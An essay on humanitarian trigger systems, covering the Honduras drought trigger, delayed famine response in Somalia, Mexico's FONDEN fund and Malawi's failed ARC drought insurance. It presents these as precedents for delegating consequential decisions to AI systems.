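# Humanitarian trigger systems as a precedent for delegating consequential decisions to AI

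## What is a humanitarian trigger, and which decisions does it take over?

A humanitarian trigger is a rule, agreed before a disaster, that releases aid or an insurance payout when a measured or forecast quantity crosses a threshold. In ordinary relief, agencies count the people in need after a drought or flood has happened and appeal to donors, and the money arrives weeks or months later. With a trigger, agencies and donors decide in advance which quantity to watch, what level will count as an emergency and what the money will buy. If the quantity does not reach that level, the funds are usually not released.

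*The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) traces the practice to early warning systems of the 1970s and to World Bank work on insurance in the early 2000s. A trigger depends on a number called the index, which may be seasonal rainfall, forecast wind damage or a modelled count of people affected. Every index is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for human need. Anticipatory action is aid delivered before a forecast shock, or before its worst effects. Aid agencies use most of their triggers for anticipatory action, while insurers also use triggers to pay out after a bad season.

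### From a rainfall forecast to cash in Honduras

A drought trigger in Honduras went off in March 2026, and its documents show the process step by step. Small farmers in the country's Dry Corridor plant maize and beans for the Primera, the rainy season that starts in May, and again for the later Postrera.

The source data are seasonal rainfall forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which issues a new one on the fifth of each month. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) aggregates them over two departments, El Paraíso and Francisco Morazán, and the resulting rainfall figure is the index. According to OCHA's *Getting ahead of drought in the Dry Corridor* (2026), staff watch the March, April and May forecasts for the Primera, and the July, August and September forecasts for the Postrera. An automated email goes out each month with the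 result.

OCHA set each threshold at the rainfall level that, based on past forecasts, would have set off the trigger in 25% of years (OCHA 2025, technical note on the Dry Corridor). There is a separate threshold for each country, season and month in which a forecast is issued, because forecasts made far ahead can be biased differently from later ones. The Honduran thresholds for 2026 and 2027 should set off the trigger, in one season or the other, about once in three years (1 in 2.92).

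The framework for neighbouring Guatemala uses the same kind of forecast. OCHA's *Guatemala* (2026) gives a return period of about 3.5 years for the first season, 4.4 for the second and 2.92 for either. If the seasons were independent, at least one would set off the trigger in about 45% of years. A return period of 2.92 years means this happens in only 34% of years, so the same dry years must often set off the trigger in both seasons.

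The plan and the money were ready before the forecast arrived. The UN's most senior humanitarian official, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, had approved the Honduran framework in 2024. The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), a UN pool of donor money, had set aside $4 million. The World Food Programme (WFP), UNICEF, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the Pan American Health Organization had agreed what each would do with its share.

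On 5 March 2026 the forecast for May to August reached the threshold, and CERF released the $4 million to protect up to 65,000 people. The agencies still had work to do before delivering aid, starting with a joint check of the target population and communities. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, and Nicaragua* (2026) describes a $1.6 million share for Honduras, with cash transfers and warning messages planned for 36,206 people. The wider package included seeds, irrigation, water treatment and malnutrition prevention.

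The forecast was right about the rain. In May, USGS's *Central and South America Seasonal Monitor* (2026) showed that most of Honduras had received no more than 30% of its normal rainfall over the previous 30 days. ACT Alliance's *Honduras Food Insecurity and Drought Emergency* (2026), an alert from a network of church-based aid groups, describes significant maize and bean losses and about 95,000 people at the emergency level of food insecurity by July. The triggered plan was for at most 65,000 people, so part of the need depended on other funding even though the trigger was accurate.

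### Four kinds of index

Honduras has a forecast trigger, which is based on predicted rainfall, while an observed-index trigger is based on measurements of what has already happened. One design for Chad backed up its rainfall forecast with a September measurement of plant growth, using a threshold of 80% of the long-term average. Measurements are usually more reliable than forecasts, but for drought they may come after the crop has failed.

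A modelled-loss trigger bases the payout on a computer model's estimate of damage or of people affected, calculated from rainfall, wind or ground shaking. Malawi's drought policy with African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme of the African Union, worked this way. A learned trigger uses a rule fitted to past data by machine learning rather than written by a person. A Red Cross team in the Philippines, for instance, trained a model on the damage from earlier typhoons to predict how many houses a coming storm would destroy. The kinds can overlap, as in the Philippine model, which is learned and also forecasts a loss.

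### What the number settles and what people keep

In Honduras, the index determines whether the money is released and in which month. People fixed the rest in advance, including the five municipalities and the sum. Other designs delegate more decisions. Under a modelled-loss policy, the payout commonly rises with the estimated loss, so the model also determines the amount. In Chad in 2026, the agencies targeted the areas where forecasters expected the worst drought, so the forecast influenced where the money went. Some frameworks delegate less than the one in Honduras. *Anticipatory Action in 2025*, the yearly count from Anticipation Hub, a platform for organisations working on anticipatory action, explains in its notes that some active frameworks have no pre-agreed sum and that the amount depends on the resources available at the time.

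People usually still decide who receives the aid and what they receive. In the Dry Corridor, according to OCHA, UN agencies lead the targeting under a set timetable and criteria. They could not target households using a rainfall figure for a whole department, because it doesn't show which households are poorest or have already sold their animals. The agencies therefore mainly hand over the decision about when to send aid. Timing matters a lot to a farmer, because cash that arrives in April can buy seed, while cash that arrives in September, after the harvest has failed, goes on food.

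Triggers also differ in how strongly they bind decision-makers once the threshold is crossed. In the weakest case, crossing it serves only as advice. Forecasters issued increasingly dire warnings about Somalia for 11 months before the UN declared a famine in July 2011. No rule tied funding to those warnings, and Labeille and Kirby recount that the international response largely failed to mobilise until the declaration.

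Some triggers go beyond advice and give permission to act. In southern Madagascar, partners combine several drought indicators into a score for each district. When a district scores 55% or more, they "can activate" the measures they planned, according to PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action for drought in Southern Madagascar*, but they may also decline to.

Under Chad's framework, payment is closer to a default that people must confirm. *From preparedness to activation* (Anticipation Hub, 2026) reports that national authorities confirmed the seasonal forecasts behind the activations of 30 April and 9 May 2026, which unlocked $4.4 million. When a forecast crosses the threshold, payment is strongly expected, but someone with local knowledge looks at the data first.

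In the most automatic systems, reaching the threshold is enough to release the money. For the Dry Corridor, OCHA writes that CERF "will make the disbursement once the trigger threshold has been reached." *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises* (Gaus, Steets and Kröner 2026), an independent evaluation of German funding, likewise describes indicators that automatically release money before a crisis fully hits. Insurance contracts also work this way, except that the insurer legally owes the payout.

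Even at this end, the Emergency Relief Coordinator endorses each UN framework before CERF commits money to it. The human judgement therefore comes months or years before the payment and covers a whole class of future cases. If the trigger isn't met, people lose the early money but may still receive aid later. Guatemala's pre-arranged $4 million, for example, neither guarantees nor rules out a later CERF grant for a severe emergency, which would need a new decision.

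### Hits, misses, false alarms and basis risk

A trigger can be wrong in two ways, as an invented example shows. Suppose a trigger has run for 20 seasons, 5 of them with drought, and released money in 6. Four of those payouts came in drought seasons, and these are hits. The other two came in seasons with adequate rain, and these are false alarms. One drought season had no payout, which is a miss. The remaining 13 seasons had neither drought nor payout.

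The hit rate is the share of droughts that the trigger caught, which was 4 out of 5, or 80%. The false-alarm share is the share of activations that turned out to be unnecessary, which was 2 out of 6, or 33%. Forecasters also use the false-alarm rate, which divides the same two false alarms by the 15 seasons without drought and gives 13%. Confusing these two false-alarm figures makes a trigger seem much better or worse than it is.

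Suppose the index is forecast rainfall as a percentage of normal, and the threshold is 80%. The designers could have chosen a lower or higher threshold.

| Money moves when forecast rain is below | Activations | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of normal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 80% of normal | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 80% | 33% |
| 90% of normal | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 44% |

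Moving the threshold from 80% to 90% catches the last drought but adds three activations, two of them false. At $4 million per activation, reaching one more drought in time costs $12 million. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm late aid does, and on how much the cash helps poor families in a year when the rains arrive after all. The rainfall data doesn't measure either effect, so whoever sets the threshold is making a judgment about both, even if they don't write it down.

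Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the designers need a better index to reduce both. A threshold chosen by frequency, as in the Dry Corridor, controls how often money is released but not how often the release is correct. A worthless forecast could be tuned to activate once in three years just as easily as a good one. There is also little data for judging accuracy. With only 5 droughts in 20 seasons, a different result for one drought changes the hit rate by 20 percentage points.

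The example treats "drought" as a plain fact, which it seldom is. Basis risk is the chance that the index and the real loss disagree, so that money fails to arrive when people need it or arrives when they do not. The forecast may be wrong about the rain, or the rain may be a poor guide to the harm because pests took the crop, food prices rose, or one valley stayed dry while the department as a whole had a fair season. In Honduras in 2026, the rainfall forecast was correct, but dry heat also brought whitefly early, and families faced rising market prices with their food reserves already gone. A rainfall index does not directly measure pests, prices or food reserves. The Madagascar partners tried to reduce this risk by comparing their indicators with past harvest shortfalls, the condition of livestock and food security before they set the threshold.

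### A season when nothing happened

A trigger should not activate in most seasons, but preparing for it costs money even when it doesn't. In Turkana, in northern Kenya, an eight-person team from the International Rescue Committee spent six months preparing to send cash ahead of a drought or flood. The team assessed needs, registered 1,300 households and watched government forecasts for the agreed signal. The threshold was never met, so no cash went out. Labeille and Kirby put the cost at roughly $112,000, or about $86 for each registered household.

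They describe it as preparation for a disaster that never came, which makes Turkana like one of the 13 uneventful seasons in the invented example. The trigger worked correctly, but households on the list were registered and then received nothing. The $112,000 paid for the ability to send cash quickly if the forecast turned bad, much as an insurance premium pays for cover in a year without a fire. One quiet season cannot show whether the price was fair, because that depends on how often the threshold would be met over many years, how much early cash is worth when it is, and how much of the preparation the team could reuse.

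### How much money moves this way

In 2025, organisations activated such frameworks 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The number of active frameworks rose from 154 to 262 in a year. The activations reached 9.6 million people, and early warnings covered many more.

The money released has grown less steadily than the number of schemes. Based on figures in PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action in 2024*, it came to $53.8 million in 2022, $198 million in 2023 and about $111 million in 2024. The average release per activation fell from about $2 million in 2023 to $0.8 million in 2025. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* attributes part of the 2023 jump to wider data collection.

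Anticipatory funding makes up less than half a percent of humanitarian spending, according to Labeille and Kirby. Development Initiatives put the share at 0.7% for 2023, counting the money available to frameworks and not only what they paid out. It compared this with earlier research in which about a fifth of humanitarian needs came from highly predictable shocks. In 2024 a group of donors and agencies encouraged donors to spend at least 5% of their humanitarian budgets on anticipatory action. Germany had reached that share in 2023, but Gaus and colleagues now recommend 10% because German cuts have effectively halved what 5% buys. Total humanitarian funding fell by 20% in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026) page.

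Triggers control the release of larger sums outside humanitarian budgets. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The State of Pre-Arranged Financing for Disasters* counts $9.4 billion of pre-arranged finance in 2024, which includes insurance and loans that governments can draw on after a disaster. Low-income countries received less than 7% of it.

The El Niño of 2026 has been a large test of the UN's triggers. By early June five frameworks had released $17.4 million, according to OCHA's *El Niño 2026–2027* (2026), and OCHA was preparing separate allocations for high-risk countries without a framework. In October, as the event strengthened, the UN released more than $50 million in emergency funding, according to Arete News' *U.N. releases $50M as extreme El Niño threatens 50M with hunger* (2026). That figure covers emergency funding in general, so it is not a total for triggers.

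The sums are small, but a formal rule already determines whether help reaches the families concerned in time. Agencies have had to work out which decisions to leave to the rule, who may question it and what to do when it is wrong. Anyone who proposes to delegate such decisions to an AI system faces the same questions and can consult the record of how agencies have answered them.

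## Why would an aid agency bind itself to a rule in advance?

A rule agreed in advance can keep an aid agency from putting off its response, though it also takes away some of the agency's freedom to act on the latest facts. In Somalia in 2010 and 2011, donors had that freedom during 11 months of warnings, and most of them delayed acting.

### Somalia, 2010–2011

*Managing Famine Risk*, from the London policy institute Chatham House, compares forecasters' warnings with the money given to the UN's 2011 appeal for Somalia. Forecasters wrote that poor rains from April to June were possible and would cause an extreme crisis. They called for substantial aid and large-scale contingency planning, warned of famine if the rains failed, and finally reported that the worst case was happening. Large sums started coming in only after the UN declared famine on 20 July 2011, according to PreventionWeb's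 *Translating early warning into early action*.

The standard estimate of the death toll comes from *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013). According to ENN's summary, *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*, the emergency killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000. About 133,000 of the dead were children under five. Excess deaths began rising in late 2010, well before relief efforts started, and peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011.

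The estimate does not show how many people earlier aid would have saved. FSNAU, the UN food security unit that helped commission the research, explains in *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* that the researchers did not evaluate the humanitarian response. In UNHCR's *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*, the UN official Philippe Lazzarini accepts that the warnings "did not trigger sufficient early action". He adds that aid workers had great difficulty reaching people in the worst-affected areas. A rainfall trigger could have released money months sooner, but agencies would still have needed a way to deliver the aid.

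### Why each donor waited

Earlier research had mostly looked for technical faults, such as poor forecasts or weak coordination. In *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, written for Chatham House, Bailey (2012) describes a humanitarian system that did not respond as warnings accumulated. He mainly blames politics, arguing that governments put foreign policy and domestic concerns before humanitarian need when they decide whether to release money early.

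In Somalia the foreign policy concern was al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that controlled the famine areas. Donors were trying to keep aid out of its hands, and Bailey thought this made delay inevitable. The Charity & Security Network notes that the United States had put the group on its terrorist list, which also created legal problems for aid organisations.

Officials also had personal reasons to wait. An official who pays early is held responsible for what looks like waste if the rains then arrive, while many governments share the blame if everyone waits and famine follows. In a news story reposted by hornwatch4rights (2013), Bailey argued that officials needed rewards for acting early and "cover" for early decisions that turned out to be wrong. A rule can provide that cover, because the official has only carried out what everyone agreed.

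Sharing the cost of relief creates another reason to wait. Suppose six donors normally split the cost of famine relief equally, and there is a 60% chance of famine. One donor could spend $10 million now, which would save $40 million in later relief if the famine comes. The expected saving is $24 million, so the group gains if somebody acts. But the donor that acts pays the full $10 million and receives only a sixth of the expected saving, or $4 million. Each donor can make the same calculation and wait for another to act. If the six had agreed beforehand to split the early payment, each would have paid about $1.7 million for an expected saving of $4 million.

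An official who waits also gets a better forecast. Waiting another month seems to do little harm when the next bulletin may make it clear whether to act, but the official can make that argument every month until the harvest fails.

### Time inconsistency and the Samaritan's dilemma

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the start but is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) sets out this idea and uses building on a flood plain as one example. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. Builders expect this and build anyway, so the government ends up with both the houses and the bill for the dams. Each of its choices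 was sensible at the time, but it would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

James Buchanan described a similar problem for charity in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975). Applied to drought, a donor would most like a government to buy insurance, with aid filling any gap. But if the government is uninsured when the drought comes, the donor would still rather help than let people starve. The government knows this, so it has less reason to pay for insurance, and nobody would believe a threat to withhold aid. One of Buchanan's suggestions was that the Samaritan could hand the decision to an agent who follows instructions fixed in advance, and a donor that adopts a trigger does something close to this.

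Buchanan's donor helps too readily and the donors in Somalia helped too slowly, but in both cases the easiest choice on the day differs from the one the donors would have agreed to beforehand. Cost-sharing and anti-terror policy also explain much of the delay in Somalia, so it is not a pure case of time inconsistency.

A trigger solves only part of Buchanan's problem. A government cannot get a larger payout from a rainfall index by being badly prepared, and the sum is usually fixed. But donors can still send more if the disaster is severe, as Guatemala's framework allows. Because everyone knows this, a trigger makes it easier to believe that a donor will pay, but does little to convince anyone that the donor will pay nothing further.

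Daniel Clarke and Stefan Dercon applied this kind of reasoning to disaster finance in *Dull Disasters?* (2016). The title refers to their hope that disaster response could become routine. They argued for a plan that sets out who will do what, a fast decision process based on evidence, and money on standby. Agencies need both the plan and the money, because without standby money they still have to appeal to donors, and without a plan they have to negotiate over how to use the money while people wait.

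### What an agency gains and gives up

The most obvious gain is speed, because the negotiations are over before the emergency begins. A rule also makes funding more predictable, and an agency will only register households or sign contracts with suppliers in a quiet year if it believes the money will come. There is also less bargaining, since donors and governments agree on the threshold before they know who will need the money first.

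In return, the agency gives up some use of information that arrives later. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm a delay does. Suppose early aid costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of losses if a drought follows. Aid sent after the harvest has failed costs the same but prevents only $15 million of losses. If *p* is the chance of drought when the forecast comes out, the average net benefit of each choice, in millions of dollars, is:

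- acting early: 40*p* − 10
- waiting until the outcome is clear: (15 − 10)*p*, or 5*p*

An agency that waits pays only when a drought happens, but acting early is still better whenever *p* is above about 29%. If late aid could prevent $30 million of losses, the cut-off would rise to 50%. An agency should therefore commit to act on weak forecasts only where late aid is a poor substitute for early aid.

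The agency sets its cut-off using what it knows when it writes the rule. If food prices later double or a border closes, that cut-off may no longer be right. An override lets officials take such changes into account, but it also gives them another chance to delay.

### Evidence from Mexico's disaster fund

The Somalia case has no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it what a rule would have achieved. There is better evidence from Mexico, where the government set up a national disaster fund, FONDEN, in 1996. The fund became fully operational in 1999. FONDEN paid to rebuild roads, water systems, clinics, schools and low-income housing. Part of the money was arranged in advance through a protected budget, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds, which pay out if a disaster meets set conditions.

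From 2004, FONDEN used a rainfall threshold to decide which municipalities could claim after heavy rain. After a storm, a state government or ministry submitted a list of municipalities it thought had been damaged. The national water authority then checked the rainfall at each one's weather stations. A municipality qualified if rain on any day reached the 90th percentile of maximum daily rainfall for that month. A committee then inspected the damage and costed the repairs to work out the amount of the claim.

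Researchers could use the threshold as a natural experiment. A municipality a few millimetres above it should resemble one a few millimetres below, except that it is more likely to receive money. Some municipalities below the threshold still qualified because of flooding or a cyclone, so the chance of funding did not jump from zero to 100% at the threshold. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of funding, a method called a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

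*Rules for Recovery* (del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2020) measured economic recovery by the brightness of night lights in satellite images. Eligible municipalities were 6% brighter than ineligible ones for a year after the disaster. An earlier version, *Insuring Growth* (de Janvry, del Valle and Sadoulet, 2016), found that the two groups looked alike in the first few months, and that the gap was widest at 15 months and had closed by 20 months. The team estimated benefits of $1.52 to $2.89 for each dollar spent, but warned that the uncertainty was too wide to pin down the effect.

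The results on deaths are more striking. Del Valle, in *Saving Lives with Pre-arranged Disaster Aid*, studied 2,742 requests for funding between 2004 and 2012. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of receiving money from 65% to 87%. Over the eight months after a disaster, municipalities just below the threshold had 0.79 more deaths per 1,000 people per year than in the same months two years earlier. Crossing the threshold reduced the figure by 0.82, erasing the increase. Dividing 0.82 by the 22-point rise in the chance of funding gives about 3.7 fewer deaths per 1,000 in municipalities whose funding depended on the threshold. For these figures to be consistent, nearly all the extra deaths just below the threshold must have happened in those municipalities, which made up only about a fifth of the total. That is possible, but it leaves the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

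The pattern of deaths suggests that the money helped by speeding up repairs, which Del Valle concluded had restored access to health care. There was no detectable effect in the first three months, when rebuilding had barely started. Deaths fell among people aged 50 or over, mainly from conditions that basic medical care can treat, and only in places that already had plenty of public doctors. The working paper put the benefits at at least 4.9 times the cost. The published version, *Saving Lives with Indexed Disaster Funds* (Del Valle 2024), lowered this to 3.2.

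FONDEN was sometimes slow. The median time from disaster to payment was 38 days, but the average was 75. According to slides in SinEmbargo's *Fondo de Desastres Naturales* (2025), the Veracruz state government was still complaining in January 2011 that FONDEN had not started reconstruction after the September 2010 floods.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Municipalities that missed out seem to have had to rebuild from their own budgets, without extra federal money, so some of the benefit must come from having more money, whether or not a rule released it. FONDEN also paid after the damage, so the studies support arranging money in advance more strongly than acting on a forecast.

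### How Mexico repealed the commitment

The law required the government to put at least 0.4% of the federal budget into FONDEN and its associated accounts each year, according to the Wilson Center's *Adiós, FONDEN*. But in October 2020 Congress voted along party lines to abolish FONDEN and 108 other trust funds, and the money went to pandemic relief. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador called FONDEN a "bottomless barrel" from which officials stole in every emergency.

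He had some grounds for the complaint. The SinEmbargo slides list medicines bought at mark-ups of up to 375% and payments for medicines that never arrived. But auditors found most of the irregularities in the states' spending rather than in the fund's management, according to Mexico Daily Post's *Flooding in Veracruz, Puebla, and Hidalgo revives the debate* (2025). Better auditing of the states would have addressed that problem more directly than abolishing the reserve.

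Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the abolition of FONDEN. It reasoned that public spending is for Congress to decide and that the state could protect people's rights through the ordinary budget, according to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema validó la extinción de 109 fideicomisos ordenada por AMLO*. But the court struck down the abolition of a separate Climate Change Fund because it was a step backwards for the right to a healthy environment, according to Energía Debate's *Inconstitucional desaparición del Fondo para el Cambio Climático, determinó la SCJN*. A court may therefore protect a commitment when it sees a close link to a constitutional right, but it did not see one for FONDEN.

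Mexico kept its catastrophe bonds. Investors had already put up the money, and the contract specified when they would lose it. When Hurricane Otis hit Acapulco in 2023, the bond for Pacific hurricanes could pay out only if the storm's central pressure was 935 millibars or lower. The final estimate at landfall was 929, according to Artemis, an insurance trade publication. The World Bank (2024) later issued a new $175 million bond for the same risk. With FONDEN gone, though, a payout goes to the Mexican treasury, and the contract does not require the government to spend it on rebuilding.

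The government was generous after Otis, allocating 61.3 billion pesos to Acapulco and a neighbouring municipality. Only 12.5 billion was for infrastructure, the kind of spending that del Valle linked to lower mortality. Another 22 billion went to direct support, which officials distributed using a census of victims. Thousands of people complained that the census had missed them, while some households received several packages of aid.

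When floods killed at least 64 people in central Mexico in 2025, the government had set aside 19 billion pesos for disasters. Jorge Cano of the think tank México Evalúa calculated that the old rule would have required 28 billion. A reserve can shrink that much once its size depends on the yearly budget. The smaller reserve may still have been enough for those floods, since officials had spent only about 3 billion pesos of it by then.

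Any commitment is weak if the body that made it can repeal it alone, as many AI developers can with their published safety commitments. Donors could reduce this risk by requiring notice before a repeal takes effect, or by putting the money under a contract with an outside party. But making repeal harder would protect a badly run fund as well as a good one.

### The 2026 El Niño

El Niño can be forecast months ahead, so it is a fair test of how much money agencies have committed in advance. Five UN frameworks had released $17.4 million by early June 2026, but agencies still had to ask donors to fund much of the remaining work. WFP's *Bracing for El Niño* announces a joint appeal with the Food and Agriculture Organization for early action to protect 8.8 million people in 22 high-risk countries. The two agencies had the forecast and knew what they wanted to do, but they could not count on the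 money until donors provided it.

The published figures count different things, so they don't add up to one pre-committed share, but they allow a rough comparison. The Honduran framework provided $4 million for up to 65,000 people, or about $62 each. At that rate, protecting 8.8 million people would cost about $540 million, roughly 30 times what the five frameworks had released by June. The real ratio could be lower if the planned help was cheaper, and agencies also had other pre-arranged money. According to allAfrica's *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31* (2026), WFP alone helped secure nearly $211 million in 2026 to protect up to 9.6 million people, but that figure covers every kind of hazard.

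Six UN agencies launched the platform in that headline to try to close the gap, announcing it on 12 November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. They aim to secure access to more than $3 billion in risk financing by 2030 and protect 75 million people, which works out to about $40 per person. Pre-arranged finance currently makes up less than 2% of humanitarian funding. The agencies plan to pool data and expertise and to work with insurers to keep costs down.

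OCHA and UNICEF have already taken out insurance for their anticipatory action programmes with the platform's support. They need it because events such as El Niño can bring drought or floods to many countries in the same season, so several triggers may draw on one fund at once. Gernot Laganda of UNICEF says in Global Issues' *New platform aims to get money moving before disaster strikes* (2026) that insurance makes the money available "even in a year when several disasters come at once." FONDEN used a similar arrangement. It paid small, frequent claims from its own reserves and covered large ones with reinsurance and bonds.

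Donors have not yet promised the full $3 billion target. Someone also has to pay the insurance premiums every year, including years without a payout. A donor short of money can stop paying them, much as Mexico's Congress stopped paying into FONDEN.

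## What happens when the index misses the disaster?

In 2015 the government of Malawi paid $4.7 million for a season of drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with its own insurance company. A severe drought followed, but ARC's model estimated that it affected only 20,594 people. The official assessment found that 6.5 million people needed food aid. ARC paid $8.1 million nine months after the president had declared an emergency.

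Before its ARC policy, Malawi held weather contracts for four years, supported by the UK and the World Bank, that depended on an index of average rainfall across the whole country. The contracts never paid out, despite droughts in those years, because good rain in one region always made up for the lack of it in another. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, gives this history as background to the ARC policy.

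### From satellite rainfall to a payout

ARC's model, Africa RiskView, goes from rainfall to money in several steps:

1. Satellite data give an estimate of the rain that fell in each ten-day period of the season.
2. The model sets a planting date. Maize starts growing after the first ten days with 20 mm of rain, even if a dry spell follows at once.
3. For each ten-day period, the model compares the water available with the water the crop needs at that stage. It treats 95% of the rain as soaking into the soil, which can carry up to 50 mm of surplus into the next period. The result for the season is an index of how far the rain met the crop's needs.
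4. The model compares each district's result with a normal year. In Malawi's policy, "normal" meant the median of the previous five seasons.
5. In districts below normal, the model combines the shortfall with fixed data on how vulnerable the population is, which gives the number of people affected.
6. The number of people affected is converted into the cost of helping them.

Some of these settings, including the crop and the length of its growing season, differ from country to country. In Malawi, ARC chose them with a working group of government officials and other specialists, a process called customisation.

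Malawi chose cover for droughts of a severity expected about once in five years. The policy would pay if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected, with a response cost above $58.58 million. Above that threshold, the payout would rise with the modelled cost, up to $30 million.

The growing season matters so much because it determines which weeks of rain count and when the crop needs the most water. In the invented season below, with all figures in millimetres, maize that ripens in 90 days needs the most water in the second month, while maize that ripens in 120 days needs the most in the third. As in the real model, the soil can carry over up to 50 mm of water.

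| Month | Rain | Need of 90-day maize | Shortfall | Need of 120-day maize | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 90 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 160 | 90 | 110 | 40 |
| 3 | 170 | 90 | 0 | 170 | 0 |
| 4 | 150 | already ripe | – | 90 | 0 |

The 90-day maize gets 250 of the 340 mm it needs, or 74%. The 120-day maize gets 410 of 450 mm, or 91%. If 85% is normal, the same rain means drought for one crop and a good season for the other.

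### 20,594 people or 6.5 million

The most detailed neutral account of what went wrong is e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which consultants wrote for the UK government, one of ARC's funders. The rains of 2015–16 came late, with long dry spells and unusual heat. Halfway through the season, the model's estimate of the number of people affected was already in the millions (e-Pact gives 2 million in one place and 4 million in another). The estimate fell to about 20,000 after several weeks of heavy rain.

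The World Food Programme's *Southern Africa Growing Season 2015-2016* describes the rain from late February as too late to help crops much in most affected areas of the region. But a crop with a long growing season would still have been in the field to use that rain, and Malawi's customised model simulated such a crop.

The model was also wrong about where the drought was. All 20,594 people it counted were in two central districts, Lilongwe and Dedza, while field assessments showed that the south was worst hit. The official count of 6.5 million was 39% of the population, according to ACT Alliance's *Malawi*. PreventionWeb's *Drought 2015-2016 Malawi Post-Disaster Needs Assessment* (2016) covers 24 affected districts across all three regions.

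The two totals measure somewhat different things. The official figure includes everyone who could not meet their food needs, whatever the reason. Some families had not recovered from the floods and drought of the year before, when 2.8 million people needed help, and maize prices had risen more than 60% above their three-year average for the season. Africa RiskView is meant to estimate only the effect of the current season's rain, so even a perfect drought model might have given a figure well below 6.5 million, though not one 300 times smaller.

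### The wrong maize

In April 2016, ARC's coordinator in the Malawian government and other members of the working group refused to sign the end-of-season report because it did not match the ruined crops they could see. ARC and the group visited three districts. ARC then hired a researcher from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources, who studied five districts and later ran a national survey.

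African Risk Capacity (ARC, 2016) gave the official explanation that November. The model was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, but many farmers had switched to a type that takes about 90. According to Reeves, the researchers found that this type made up 60% of the maize planted. When ARC corrected the ripening period, the modelled number of people affected rose from 20,594 to about 2 million.

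The government had helped bring about the switch. It expected an El Niño year, so it advised farmers to plant fast-ripening maize and distributed the seed to about 1.8 million people through a subsidy programme. One part of the government was therefore promoting the new maize while the customised model was still based on the old. Some members of the working group told e-Pact that the group had too little contact with agricultural staff in the districts, who could have told them what farmers were growing.

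E-Pact concluded that the wrong maize was probably a significant cause of the error, but could not confirm that it accounted for the whole gap. The university's survey confirmed the switch, but it also found low yields in both fast and slow types. About half the farmers (53%) said that heat had made the dry spells worse, and the model did not include the season's actual temperatures. It also did not adjust for water shortages doing more harm at some stages of growth than at others, although a three-week dry spell had struck many crops as they flowered.

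ARC's own tests give another reason for doubt. Reeves obtained slides that ARC staff had shown the working group on 18 August 2016. Changing the type of maize had raised the model's estimate of the number of people affected, but not by enough for a payout. The later run, with the university's data, crossed the threshold, but by then everyone knew roughly what answer would look right. In the slides, ARC staff wrote that they might need a different kind of model if their corrections did not produce an estimate that "seems more plausible". If people keep adjusting a model until it fits a known outcome, the fit is weak evidence that they have found the cause. The fit was also loose, since the model's estimate of 2 million was less than a third of the official figure.

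### A good record on past droughts

ARC checked the original model and found that it had "performed as expected" with the settings and rainfall data it was given. ARC also said the satellite data matched Malawi's rain gauges, although some Malawian technicians told e-Pact they had found a correlation of only 60% and would have liked more testing before the government bought the policy. ARC attributed the mistake to a factual claim about farming that nobody had checked in the fields that year.

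Testing the model on earlier droughts did not reveal the problem. ARC had helped persuade Malawi by showing that the model would have triggered payouts after past droughts. But farmers had been switching to fast-ripening maize over the previous four seasons, so an assumption that worked for the older droughts was already becoming outdated. In its August slides, ARC suggested that the mistake may have come from focusing on matching historic droughts instead of current farming.

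A model can also have a good historical record because its errors happen to cancel out. ARC staff wrote that the model's inaccuracies usually cancelled out, but that in Malawi they had all skewed the result in the same direction in a "perfect storm". For example, leaving out temperature does little harm in a season of average heat, but in 2015–16 it made the crop look healthier than it was, as did the model's assumption of a long growing season.

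The five-year comparison made the problem worse because most of those seasons had been dry. This lowered the standard for a normal year, and only two districts fell below it. Reeves points out that even a ten-year comparison would have picked up more districts. With such a short period, a run of droughts makes the index less likely to respond to the next one, just when families have used up their savings and food stocks.

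ARC calculated that the same policy would have paid $15.6 million for the 2014–15 season, had Malawi held it then. Far fewer people needed food aid after that harvest than after the next one, for which the policy at first paid nothing. The 2014–15 result does show why ARC looks at rain in ten-day periods. FEWS NET's *Southern Africa Special Report* (2016), from a US-funded famine warning network, explains that total rainfall in southern Malawi that season was near normal but so badly distributed that crops suffered. An index based only on the season's total would probably have missed the damage.

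### Reconstructing the $8.1 million

As late as May 2017, Reeves could find no detailed public account of the model's results for Malawi. The policy terms and reported figures are enough to reconstruct them roughly, but the reconstructed figures are estimates, not ARC's own calculation.

- **Cost per person:** $58.58 million divided by 1.39 million people is about $42 each.
- **Original result:** 20,594 people at $42 each comes to about $0.9 million, far below the threshold.
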